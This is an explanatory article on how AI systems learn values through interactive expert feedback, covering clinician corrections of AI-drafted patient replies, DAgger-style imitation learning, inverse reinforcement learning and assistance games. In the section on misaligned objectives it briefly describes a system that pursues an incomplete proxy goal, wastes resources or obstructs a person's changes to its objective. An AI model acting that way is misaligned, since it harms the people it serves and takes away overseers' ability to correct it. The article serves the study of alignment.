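# How AI systems learn values through interaction with human experts

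## What it means for an AI system to learn from experts interactively

Interactive learning trains an AI system in rounds, and the system's current behaviour determines what feedback it gets next. The system does some work, experts respond to it, and developers use the responses to change the system before it does more. Researchers study the method as a way to teach skills and to achieve value alignment, which means making an AI system act on the goals and values people intend it to have.

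Definitions of value alignment vary considerably in the literature. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and defined alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI systems, because what people want shifts with context and over time. One of their examples is a social media user who at first wants entertainment and later wants to use the platform more mindfully. A feed that suited this user at first may no longer do so, even if the feed stays the same.

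In this field, an expert is someone whose training or experience makes their judgment more reliable than a layperson's. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose its next action or output. In a system that writes text, the policy is the language model and each reply is an action. A reward model is a separate model that learns to predict how an expert would score an output. It replaces the expert during training, which can require far more scores than experts have time to give.

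### One round of the loop

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. A clinician reads each draft, changes it where necessary and sends it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025, and reports that in live pilots clinicians nearly always had to edit before sending. If the hospital also used those edits to improve the model, one round would go like this:

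1. A patient asks whether to take a blood-pressure tablet on the morning of an operation, and the current policy drafts a reply.
2. The draft reaches a clinician. Here every draft does; in other settings an algorithm picks the cases.
3. The clinician responds, for instance by rewriting a sentence, rejecting the draft or explaining what is wrong with it.
4. Developers turn the response into an update. They can train the policy directly on the corrected reply, or train a reward model on many such responses and then adjust the policy until its drafts score well.
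5. The updated policy drafts the next replies. Some old mistakes have gone and some new ones have appeared, so the clinicians now see drafts that the earlier policy would not have produced.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the cycle in the notation of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from numerical rewards. At each step the system observes something about the state of the world, *s*, and chooses an action, *a*. A true reward function, *r*(*s*, *a*), would give the worth of every choice, but nobody has access to it. Training instead uses an estimate, *r̂*(*s*, *a*), which people keep revising through their feedback. The system learns to choose actions that give the highest expected total of *r̂*, with later rewards counting for less. Metz and colleagues add that in many settings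 a true reward function may not exist, because people's judgments are subjective and sometimes inconsistent.

An update can be as simple as revising the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, whose use of AI drafts rose from 12% to 20% after refinements to the prompt.

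### The contrast with a fixed dataset

The alternative to interactive learning is to train once on a fixed dataset of examples or ratings, which developers collect before training and do not add to in response to what the system does. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) did this with patient messages in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*. They took 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies from the portal of a rural US health system, and trained three small language models on 144,000 of them. The models learned from clinicians' past replies but received no clinician feedback on their own drafts.

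Training on such a dataset can fail to teach a model to ask patients about their symptoms. In the test sets, 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts both from models without special training and from models trained on the 144,000 conversations. This is probably because the training replies came from clinicians working under ordinary time pressure, whereas paid clinicians with a guide to good replies wrote two of the three test sets. Clinicians who corrected the drafts day by day could have supplied the missing questions. But Seegmiller and colleagues raised the share to 29% with a second fixed dataset, using AI agents to build training pairs around each theme of a good reply, including questions. Developers can therefore repair a fixed dataset once somebody notices what it lacks, while interactive training lets experts notice and correct such gaps as the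 model learns.

Interactive learning is also relevant to distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets when it acts. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* makes a broader argument for teaching robots interactively instead of recording demonstrations and leaving the robot to learn from them alone. It claims that a robot that learns with a person involved needs fewer examples, fits that person's preferences better and explores more safely.

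### The forms an expert's response can take

| Form | In the hospital example | Information it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The clinician writes a reply from scratch | One good answer, with no indication of what the system would have got wrong |
| Corrected action | The clinician changes "six hours" to "two hours" in a draft | The place where the draft failed, and a version that is better |
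| Comparison | The clinician picks the better of two drafts | An order between the two, which may both be poor |
| Score | The clinician gives a draft 4 out of 10 | Roughly how good the draft is, without the reason |
| Written critique | "Too long: she will miss the warning about bleeding" | A reason, which may apply to other drafts if the system interprets it correctly |
| Rule | "After surgery, always ask about fever" | An instruction for a whole class of cases, including ones the expert has never seen, usually without its exceptions |

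*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines several of these forms exactly. A demonstration does not depend on anything the system has done. A correction must improve on a stretch of the system's own behaviour, so it always includes a comparison in which the new version is better than the old one. Choosing between two drafts conveys at most one bit of information, and a score from 1 to 10 conveys at most about 3.3 bits. A rewritten paragraph can convey far more but takes far longer to produce. Developers still often prefer comparisons because they assume people find relative judgments easier than absolute ones.

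Terminology varies between papers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "critique" to mean a direct judgment of one piece of behaviour, often just good or bad, which corresponds to a score in the table.

### Errors of skill and errors of value

An expert may correct an AI system's mistakes of fact or skill, or its mistakes about what matters. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether better knowledge or ability would have prevented the mistake.

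In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) recorded both kinds. Nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting drafts from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The study collected corrections without training the model on them, so it covers only the experts' side of the interaction. Some corrections were plainly factual. In one draft, the answer to whether surgeons put a needle in the eye was no, and a doctor changed it to yes. Another draft gave the fasting time as six hours, which suits general anaesthesia, but cataract surgery normally needs only local anaesthesia and two hours of fasting.

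The researchers counted 63 deletions of material that the doctors thought unnecessary, compared with 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content. The doctors also wanted shorter, more conversational answers, and a firm "no" to swimming in the first month where the model hedged. An entirely accurate draft can still fail by these standards. Seegmiller and colleagues found a similar imbalance that may have more serious consequences. Models without special training offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, while clinicians did so in 34% and 19% of their replies. They warn that this could encourage overdiagnosis and overtreatment.

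Errors of fact and errors of value need different evidence. A textbook can settle how long a patient should fast, but not how much a worried patient should hear about unlikely complications. Some clinicians told Seegmiller and colleagues that advice on what to do if things go wrong burdens patients more than it helps them, though whether anyone is an expert on values is itself disputed. An edit alone often doesn't show which kind of error the expert was correcting. One eye doctor deleted a sentence saying that medicines used in surgery might cause drowsiness. The doctor thought it unnecessary, but a system that learned only from the deletion could just as easily come to treat the statement as false.

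### The case for interaction as a route to alignment

People cannot write their values down completely in advance, but they can often recognise a violation when they see one. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, observes that even experts in a field make mistakes when they write a reward function by hand, and that demonstrations and preferences are much easier to obtain, though ambiguous and noisy. McKinlay and colleagues likewise report that people struggle to express values outside concrete examples. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a parallel with economics, where parties to a contract cannot foresee everything, so they sometimes sign an incomplete one and plan to renegotiate when they know more.

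*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states the argument mathematically. A person cares about *L* features of the world, which compete for limited resources, but can include only *J* < *L* of them in the system's objective. The paper's example is a recommendation feed with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

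Suppose such a feed starts in balance, with each feature at 5 and a total of 20. If no feature can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement will push those two up to about 7.1 each and let the other two fall to zero. Its own score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total drops from 20 to 14.1. With a lower floor, the true total would drop further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off by any given amount, provided that the neglected features can fall far enough and that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

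In the interactive version, the person inspects the state of the world at regular intervals and either issues a new objective or switches the system off. Each new objective names the *J* features that, when improved, currently bring the most utility for the resources used. Small steps towards this objective always raise true utility if the system wastes no resources, moves slowly compared with the interval between inspections, and does not obstruct the person's changes. If the system can waste resources, this guarantee no longer holds, and the person's safest strategy is to switch it off immediately, gaining nothing.

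### What the argument assumes about the expert

This proof assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world and knows which features matter most. In practice, an expert has to notice the fault in a particular draft, decide it is worth correcting, and correct it in a way that reflects what people want from the system.

Experts don't always notice an AI system's errors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Review can still greatly reduce errors. *For the record*, a September 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6%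 to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. It adds that omissions are especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

Experts also leave some drafts uncorrected that they would have written differently. One eye doctor kept the advice to wait a week before washing one's hair, though he would have said two weeks, because the draft was "not completely wrong". A system that took his silence for approval would learn the wrong interval. Silence can also be mistaken for disapproval. In the New York study, the software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so the fact that those drafts went unused is little evidence of their quality.

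Correction takes time as well. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Dartmouth's account of work by Seegmiller and colleagues, suggests that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply, though the study did not time anyone. Sharma and colleagues timed doctors and found almost no difference, with replies taking about 50 seconds when doctors edited a draft by hand and 52 when they wrote from scratch.

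### Stand-in experts

Because experts' time is scarce, many experiments have a stronger AI model play the human expert. In a literature search that ended in November 2023, McKinlay and colleagues found that most tests of value alignment relied on simulation or theoretical proof, and few involved both people and AI systems.

In experiments from 2025, for example, Metz and colleagues trained expert policies for each of ten simulated tasks, such as robot walking and highway driving. The best of these policies supplied the demonstrations and corrections, and software computed scores and comparisons from the simulator's true reward. A design like this lets researchers check what the learner has learned against a known right answer, repeat the training many times, and add errors of a chosen size to the feedback. It can also show that a method fails even with a near-perfect teacher, which is good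 evidence against the method.

Simulated feedback cannot show what people would notice, how consistent they would be or how soon they would tire. The feedback that generally worked best in these experiments was a description, which assigns a value to a whole group of similar situations. The software produced each description by averaging the true reward over the group, but a human expert would not know that average. Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to find out what errors real feedback contains.

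Researchers also use stand-ins to measure results. Seegmiller and colleagues had a language model compare each draft with a clinician's written reply and count what the clinician would need to add or delete. By this estimate, the best drafts, which came from 2025 models, would cut editing by 25 to 26%, compared with 24% for a colleague's reply used as a draft. The judging model agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time, so it measures the differences between two texts well, but it doesn't show whether a clinician would bother to make the edits. The eye doctors, who could edit their drafts directly, left 110 out of 144 unchanged.

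## Experts correcting the system's own actions

Imitation learning trains a policy to do what an expert does. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers train the policy on recorded expert examples and don't consult the expert again. The policy then has examples only for situations the expert got into, and its own mistakes can lead it into others, where it has nothing to copy. In interactive methods, the system acts first and the expert then says what it should have done.

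### How small mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a racing game, Super Tux Kart. A person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and the researchers trained a policy to choose the same steering from the same images. The policy kept falling off the track, and recording more laps did not help. The person's laps were very similar to each other, so they rarely showed how to recover from a bad position. The policy's own errors therefore led it into situations unlike those in its training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

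A small error rate can cause many failures in this way. Suppose a policy picks a wrong action 1% of the time and the task takes 100 steps. The chance of at least one mistake is 63%. If a mistake affects only its own step, the policy will fail on an average of one step per task. If the first mistake makes every later step fail too, the average rises to about 37 steps.

Ross and Bagnell had proved a general bound in 2010. Let *ε* be the policy's error rate in the situations that the expert visits, let *H* be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The expected total cost of behaviour cloning then exceeds the expert's by at most *εH*². The bound grows with the square of *H* because a longer task has more steps at which the policy can make a mistake and more later steps that each mistake can affect. In the example, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. That is the highest cost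 possible, so the bound doesn't rule out failure at every step. It is a worst case, but in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the length.

### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest version it works like this:

1. The expert does the task, and developers record each situation together with the expert's action.
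2. Developers train a first policy on these records.
3. The policy does the task itself, mistakes included.
4. The expert goes through the situations that the policy reached and gives the action they would have taken in each.
5. Developers add these answers to all the earlier examples and train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds, and developers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

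During step 3, developers can also replace the policy's action with the expert's at random, with a probability that shrinks each round. Early policies are often so poor that they end up in situations a better policy would never reach, and occasional actions from the expert get them out.

The bound for DAgger is *μεH* plus a constant. *ε* is the error rate in the situations that the policies themselves reach, and *μ* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With an error rate of 1%, 100 steps and *μ* = 5, the bound is 5 plus the constant, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning.

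If a single wrong action can ruin the whole task, *μ* is close to *H* and the advantage disappears. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Guide Your Learner* that this can happen in settings where one bad action can do a lot of harm. The bound also assumes that some policy of the chosen type can copy the expert closely in all the situations that come up. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that the bound does not guarantee good performance from limited data.

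In the racing game, where the expert was a person, DAgger needed about 1,000 labelled images per round, or one lap. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and after 15 it never did. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the behaviour-cloned policy had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. With DAgger the policy got stuck too, but the planner then supplied the right action for that position, and later policies learned to get free. They travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

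The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the policy identified the letters of each word one at a time and used its previous prediction to help with the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In this task, a wrong prediction changes only a small part of the next input, so there is less distribution shift to correct.

### Whether interaction is worth its price

For more than a decade, the difference between *εH*² and *μεH* was the standard theoretical argument for interaction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the difference arose because earlier analyses had the policy minimise the number of actions on which it differed from the expert. The paper instead used logarithmic loss, the usual choice for training language models. The penalty is log(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's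 actual action. It is about 0.1 when *p* is 90% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%.

With this loss, the return of behaviour cloning falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times

*R* log *B* / *n*

where *R* is the maximum total return for one run of the task, *B* is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and *n* is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear separately. If each step can earn up to 1 point, *R* equals *H*, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length and no longer with its square.

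The proof compares whole runs of the task instead of single steps. The policy and the expert are in the same situation until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. If the policy would depart from the expert in few of the expert's runs, it will also do so in few of its own, and each of those runs can lose at most *R*.

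Foster and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every method, interactive or not. In a problem they constructed with two states, two actions and easy recovery (*μ* = 1), no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times *H*/*n*. Behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss already achieves this rate. If supervision is measured by the number of complete runs for which the expert supplies every action, interactive methods cannot, in general, do better than behaviour cloning.

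The result requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do, and the learner to be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. If the learner can't, the length of the task can again multiply the error. The bound above also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. When experts vary, the learner needs more demonstrations, though interaction gives no general advantage in that case either.

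Interaction can still help greatly with particular problems. In one of the paper's examples, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but any mistake is easy to correct on the next move. DAgger only has to learn the correction, while behaviour cloning has to learn the difficult first move. Foster and colleagues call this example "somewhat contrived", but they expect interaction to help in practice, depending on the problem. Their experiments used trained neural networks as stand-in experts. The shortfall did not grow with the length of the task in simulated walking and an Atari game, but it did when the task was to close brackets in the right order, because longer sequences require a more complex policy.

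#### Counting single corrections

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, replied that the comparison counts the wrong thing, because an expert doesn't have to label every step of a run. If the expert labels all 100 steps before the policy changes, the later labels can't benefit from anything the policy might have learned from the earlier ones. In Li and Zhang's algorithm, Stagger, the current policy does the task, the expert gives the right action for one randomly chosen situation from the run, and the policy updates immediately.

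After *N* such corrections, the shortfall from the expert's return is at most about

*μH* log *B* / *N*.

To compare this with behaviour cloning, Li and Zhang set a price *C* for one correction, relative to one recorded step of a demonstration. They expect *C* to be at least 1. For the price of *N* corrections, developers could buy *CN*/*H* complete demonstrations. Using this number for *n* in the bound of Foster and colleagues gives

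*RH* log *B* / (*CN*).

Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when *C* is well below *R*/*μ*, that is, when corrections are cheap and mistakes are easy to recover from.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a maximum return of 100, a recovery cost of 5, a price of 3 per correction and log *B* = 10. With 10,000 corrections, the interactive bound is 5 × 100 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.5. The same budget would buy 300 demonstrations, which give a bound of 100 × 100 × 10 / 30,000, or about 3.3. (Both figures leave out constants and the allowance for bad luck in sampling.) Because *R*/*μ* is 20, corrections would remain the better purchase up to a price of about 20. If the recovery cost were 50, the interactive bound would rise to 5, and demonstrations would be the better purchase at a price of 3.

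To collect 10,000 corrections one at a time, the system has to do the task 10,000 times. Li and Zhang assume in their calculation that these attempts cost nothing. That is reasonable in a simulator, but with a real robot or messages to real patients, the failed attempts might cost more than the expert's time.

Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated control tasks (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D) in which a body has to move under its own power. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and trained neural networks again stood in for human experts. When a correction was assumed to take as much expert effort as a recorded step, Stagger generally learned faster and more steadily than behaviour cloning. With half as many labels, it still matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, which are easier.

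Developers can also combine demonstrations with corrections. Li and Zhang illustrate why with an expert who drives along the edge of a cliff and occasionally slips down to a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never enters, so a behaviour-cloned policy that ends up there has not learned how to leave. A policy that learns only from corrections at first keeps falling off the cliff before it reaches anything else worth correcting. Demonstrations of driving along the edge, plus a few corrections in the rest area, solve both problems. In the four control tasks, a suitable mixture did better than either source alone when each correction was assumed to take twice as much expert effort as a recorded step.

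### Who decides when the expert steps in

In DAgger, a human expert must say how they would steer while the policy is steering, so the vehicle does not respond to them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this is less safe and probably makes the answers worse, because the controls seem to the expert to lag. In their human-gated variant, the expert watches and takes over whenever the policy seems to be getting into trouble. The expert then has real control and can bring the vehicle back to safety, and the policy learns from those stretches of driving. In simulated and real driving tests, HG-DAgger performed better than both DAgger and behaviour cloning. It also learns a safety threshold for the policy's uncertainty, which helps to predict where the finished policy will drive well.

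The expert has to watch the whole run closely, notice trouble early enough to intervene, and judge when to hand back control. Liu and colleagues consider human gating unreliable because people are inconsistent about when they intervene. As with the drafts the eye doctors left unedited, a lack of intervention doesn't prove that the system acted well.

Other variants let the system decide when to ask for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) does so when a situation is new or risky. It treats a situation as new when several policies it has trained disagree, and as risky when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. The expert no longer has to watch all the time, but must be available at short notice and may have to take over without having seen the situation develop. *TimelyDAgger* (2026), which applies the approach to robots, identifies the timing of the handover as a key influence on how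 useful the expert's corrections are and how much the policy improves.

Asking the expert only when the system is uncertain can save a lot of expert effort. In *DADAgger*, Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) sent the expert only the situations in which slightly altered copies of the policy disagreed most. On a simulated running task, this matched DAgger with as little as 10% of the questions. On a car-racing task with 20% of the questions, every training run succeeded, compared with 40% of runs when the algorithm picked situations at random, but each setting had only five runs.

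The method's weak point is that the algorithm does not send a wrong action to the expert if the policy is confident in it. Haridas and colleagues sometimes saw the policy make such confident mistakes. Without a correction, the policy can learn nothing from a failure and repeat it. In an experiment that started with no demonstrations, 30 of the 50 rounds ended in similar failures, possibly for this reason.

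In Liu and colleagues' method, the expert takes over only when the policy's action would reduce the expected return by more than a set threshold. The method reached near-expert performance in a driving simulator and in Atari games with much less expert involvement than earlier methods. However, the method requires knowing the expert's own action and the value of each action, which is easier when the expert is a program than when it is a person.

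### The same idea for language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task over many turns, for instance by searching files, running commands and reading the results. Everything it has done so far becomes part of the input for its next action, so an early mistake can affect every later action. From late 2025, several groups adapted DAgger to such agents. In the three projects below, the expert is a stronger AI model, and none tested corrections from people.

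In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) first checked whether distribution shift occurs in this setting. They compared agents trained on recordings of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude itself on the same software problems. The difference shrank slightly over the first ten turns, grew sharply until about turn 30 and then kept rising.

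To fix this, the researchers had the weaker model start a task and hand it over to the stronger one at a randomly chosen turn, up to turn 30. The stronger model received the history with no hint that another model had produced it. In one case, the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the stronger model then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The researchers kept only the runs whose final code passed all the tests, and trained the weaker model only on the stronger model's turns.

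Lauffer and colleagues measured the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A student model with 32 billion parameters solved 31.2% of them at the start. It solved 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete runs by Claude, and 39.0% after training on 961 handover runs and 961 complete runs. The best mixture, with 2,000 complete runs, reached 40.0%. The comparison with other groups' models is less clear, because an earlier model trained on about 5,000 complete runs scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%.

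The choice of training data mattered as much as the handover. When the student also trained on its own turns before the handover, it solved only 31.8%, and nearly all the benefit disappeared. Including runs in which the agent passed every test but repeatedly opened the same files reduced the result to 36.4%, even though these runs made up less than 4% of the data.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either a stronger teacher model or a weaker student model is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. Whichever model acts, the student trains on the action the teacher would have taken. The teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 and 8 billion. Each student was tested on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified,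 and the table shows the share it solved.

| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Behaviour cloning from the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone and learns to match the teacher's word probabilities | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

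Behaviour cloning accounts for most of the improvement here, and correction adds another four to six percentage points. The advantage of correction may grow with more data. On a subset of 100 tasks, behaviour cloning reached 20% and then fell to 19% as the researchers added recordings, while the turn-by-turn method rose to 26%. Each task counts for a full percentage point in a set this small, but the pattern matches the racing game, where the policy learned nothing new from extra laps by the expert.

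*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) examines how long a stronger "teacher" model should stay in control when it takes over from a student model. After a first round of behaviour cloning, the student attempts each task, and the teacher takes over at a random point for one step, a few steps or the rest of the task. The alternative is to spend the money on additional complete demonstrations. The study counts everything the teacher produces, including work the researchers later discard.

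Short takeovers were clearly better value on command-line tasks. When the teacher took over for three steps at a time, the student scored 5.4 percentage points higher than the best model trained only on demonstrations, though the margin is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.4 points), and the teacher cost 83% less. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, two-step takeovers raised the score by half a point and cut the teacher's cost by 20%. In a simulated household, only takeovers that lasted until the end of the task clearly improved on the starting model. They cut the teacher's cost by 5%, and their advantage over the best demonstration-only model was within the margin of error.

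Having the teacher take over for a single step was usually too little. On the command-line tasks, three-step takeovers scored 7.8 points higher than single-step ones and cost only 11% more. One action may not be enough to show how to recover from an error, and the teacher has to process the whole history each time it takes over, however briefly. A human expert would also need to read what the agent had done before correcting it, so short stretches of correction could plausibly suit people as well, but these experiments cannot confirm it.

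They also cover only one side of alignment. In all of these tasks a program can check the outcome, by running tests or comparing answers, so the corrections fix errors of skill. The tasks don't show whether a few corrections would be enough to convey what an expert considers important.

### What copying actions leaves out

Imitation is attractive for value alignment because the expert never has to say what they are trying to achieve. The bounds above hold for any reward within the stated range, so a policy that copies the expert closely enough will do nearly as well as the expert by any such standard, including ones the expert could not have written down. Such close copying also reproduces the expert's errors and prejudices, and Li and Zhang note that the expert's performance limits what the policy can achieve.

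A policy can also match the expert's actions without learning the reasons for them. In Super Mario Bros., the planner jumped to get past obstacles, but the behaviour-cloned policy learned to jump at a certain distance from them. The two looked the same until Mario was right up against an obstacle, where the policy didn't jump. DAgger fixed this by adding the right action for that position to the training data. The policy still had no representation of the jump's purpose, so it could have failed in the same way in another unfamiliar position.

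The same limitation applies when the expert's reasons involve values. Suppose a clinician removes a list of rare complications from the system's draft reply because the patient is frightened. The next patient may be calm and want to know every risk. If the system has learned only to leave out such lists, it will get that reply wrong and the clinician will have to correct it again. It might avoid the second mistake if it could work out the clinician's goal from the first correction.

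## Inferring an expert's goals and knowing when to ask

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an expert's goal from recorded behaviour. It estimates which reward function the expert was trying to maximise, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. A system that has learned the goal may eventually pursue it better than the expert does.

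### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

To infer an expert's goals from behaviour, a system must assume something about how people act on their goals. Most methods assume that the expert acts optimally or nearly optimally. In a common version, called noisy rationality, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is the action's value to the expert and *β* measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. If *β* is 1 and one action is worth 2 units more than another, the expert chooses it about 7.4 times as often. If *β* is 0, the expert chooses at random.

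Even a perfectly rational expert's behaviour fits many reward functions. Doubling every reward changes none of the expert's choices, which is harmless because the system would also act the same way. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since all actions are then equally good. Ambiguity causes trouble when goals recommend the same action in the situations observed so far but different actions later. For example, the clinician who cut the list of rare complications may have wanted to spare a frightened patient, or may just prefer short replies. The clinician's edits to other messages could separate these two goals, because only a preference for short replies would explain trimming a long but cheerful message. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing the expert in a wide enough range of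 situations resolves this kind of ambiguity, provided that the expert always acts optimally.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and then maximise it. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, but this method could teach it to want coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it less than one who explains the steps, shows where the spare beans are and lets the robot try.

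Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, *r*(*s*, *h*, *a*; *θ*), which depends on the state of the world *s*, the human's action *h*, the robot's action *a* and a parameter *θ* that describes what the human wants. The human knows *θ*, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over possible values of *θ*. At each step, both players see the state, act, and then see each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

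Later papers call these assistance games. Because the reward is shared, the robot gains by finding out what the human wants and the human gains by showing the robot, so neither needs a separate reward for learning or teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its current probabilities for *θ*, without remembering the whole history. But calculating the best policies is still very hard in games of realistic size.

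### Why a good teacher departs from good performance

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is from 0 to 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human trying only to do the task well would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes the human is acting this way would infer from two staples that *θ* is between 0 and 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that *θ* is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own work but gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each gives a higher total for any *θ* between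 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward settings. In one illustration, the ordinary expert went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, while the instructive expert visited both good areas. The robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations. However, a program played the human. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) cautions that people may find optimal teaching harder than doing the task well, because they also have to consider how the robot learns.

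The robot can also learn more if it assumes the human is teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a game in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the only good move for shape A is to place a block at the side, while for shape B the side and the top are equally good. A robot that assumes the human is only building would expect a side move with probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B. If its earlier probability for A was *b*, a side move raises it to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). Starting from 25%, it reaches only 40%, so the robot goes on building B. Whenever *b* is below a third, a human who wants A has no move that can stop this robot from building the wrong shape.

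A robot that expects to be taught would infer from a side move that the person wants A, because someone who wanted B would have used the top to avoid confusion. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the person's goal in a single step for a class of games where each goal can be matched with its own action.

A system that assumes an expert is teaching may misread one who isn't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that in any game with a shared reward, taking actions at face value is more robust to a wrong assumption about the human, and their experiments with human data supported this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that looks for teaching responds more to what people do, which gives people more control even if the assumption is inaccurate. However, their proof covers a special class of games, and they tested the method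 on a simple block-building example. For experts who don't know how the system learns, the literal reading looks like the safer default.

### When a question is worth its cost

A system that is unsure of the expert's goal can also ask. Suppose the one drafting replies to patients gives equal probability to the two explanations above, sparing frightened patients and keeping replies short. The clinician now cuts a list of rare complications but leaves a long paragraph of reassurance. Such an edit has probability 0.8 if the goal is to spare the patient and 0.3 if it is brevity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the clinician wants to spare the patient rises to

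0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

If acting on the wrong goal means a loss of 10, the expected loss from going ahead is now 0.27 × 10 = 2.7. Asking a question means a loss of 1, for the clinician's time, and in this example the answer reveals the goal. The table shows what happens if the clinician makes more edits of the same kind, assuming the edits are independent given the goal.

| Edits seen | Probability that the goal is brevity | Expected cost of acting | Cheaper option |
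|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | Ask |
| 1 | 27% | 2.7 | Ask |
| 2 | 12% | 1.2 | Ask |
| 3 | 5% | 0.5 | Act |

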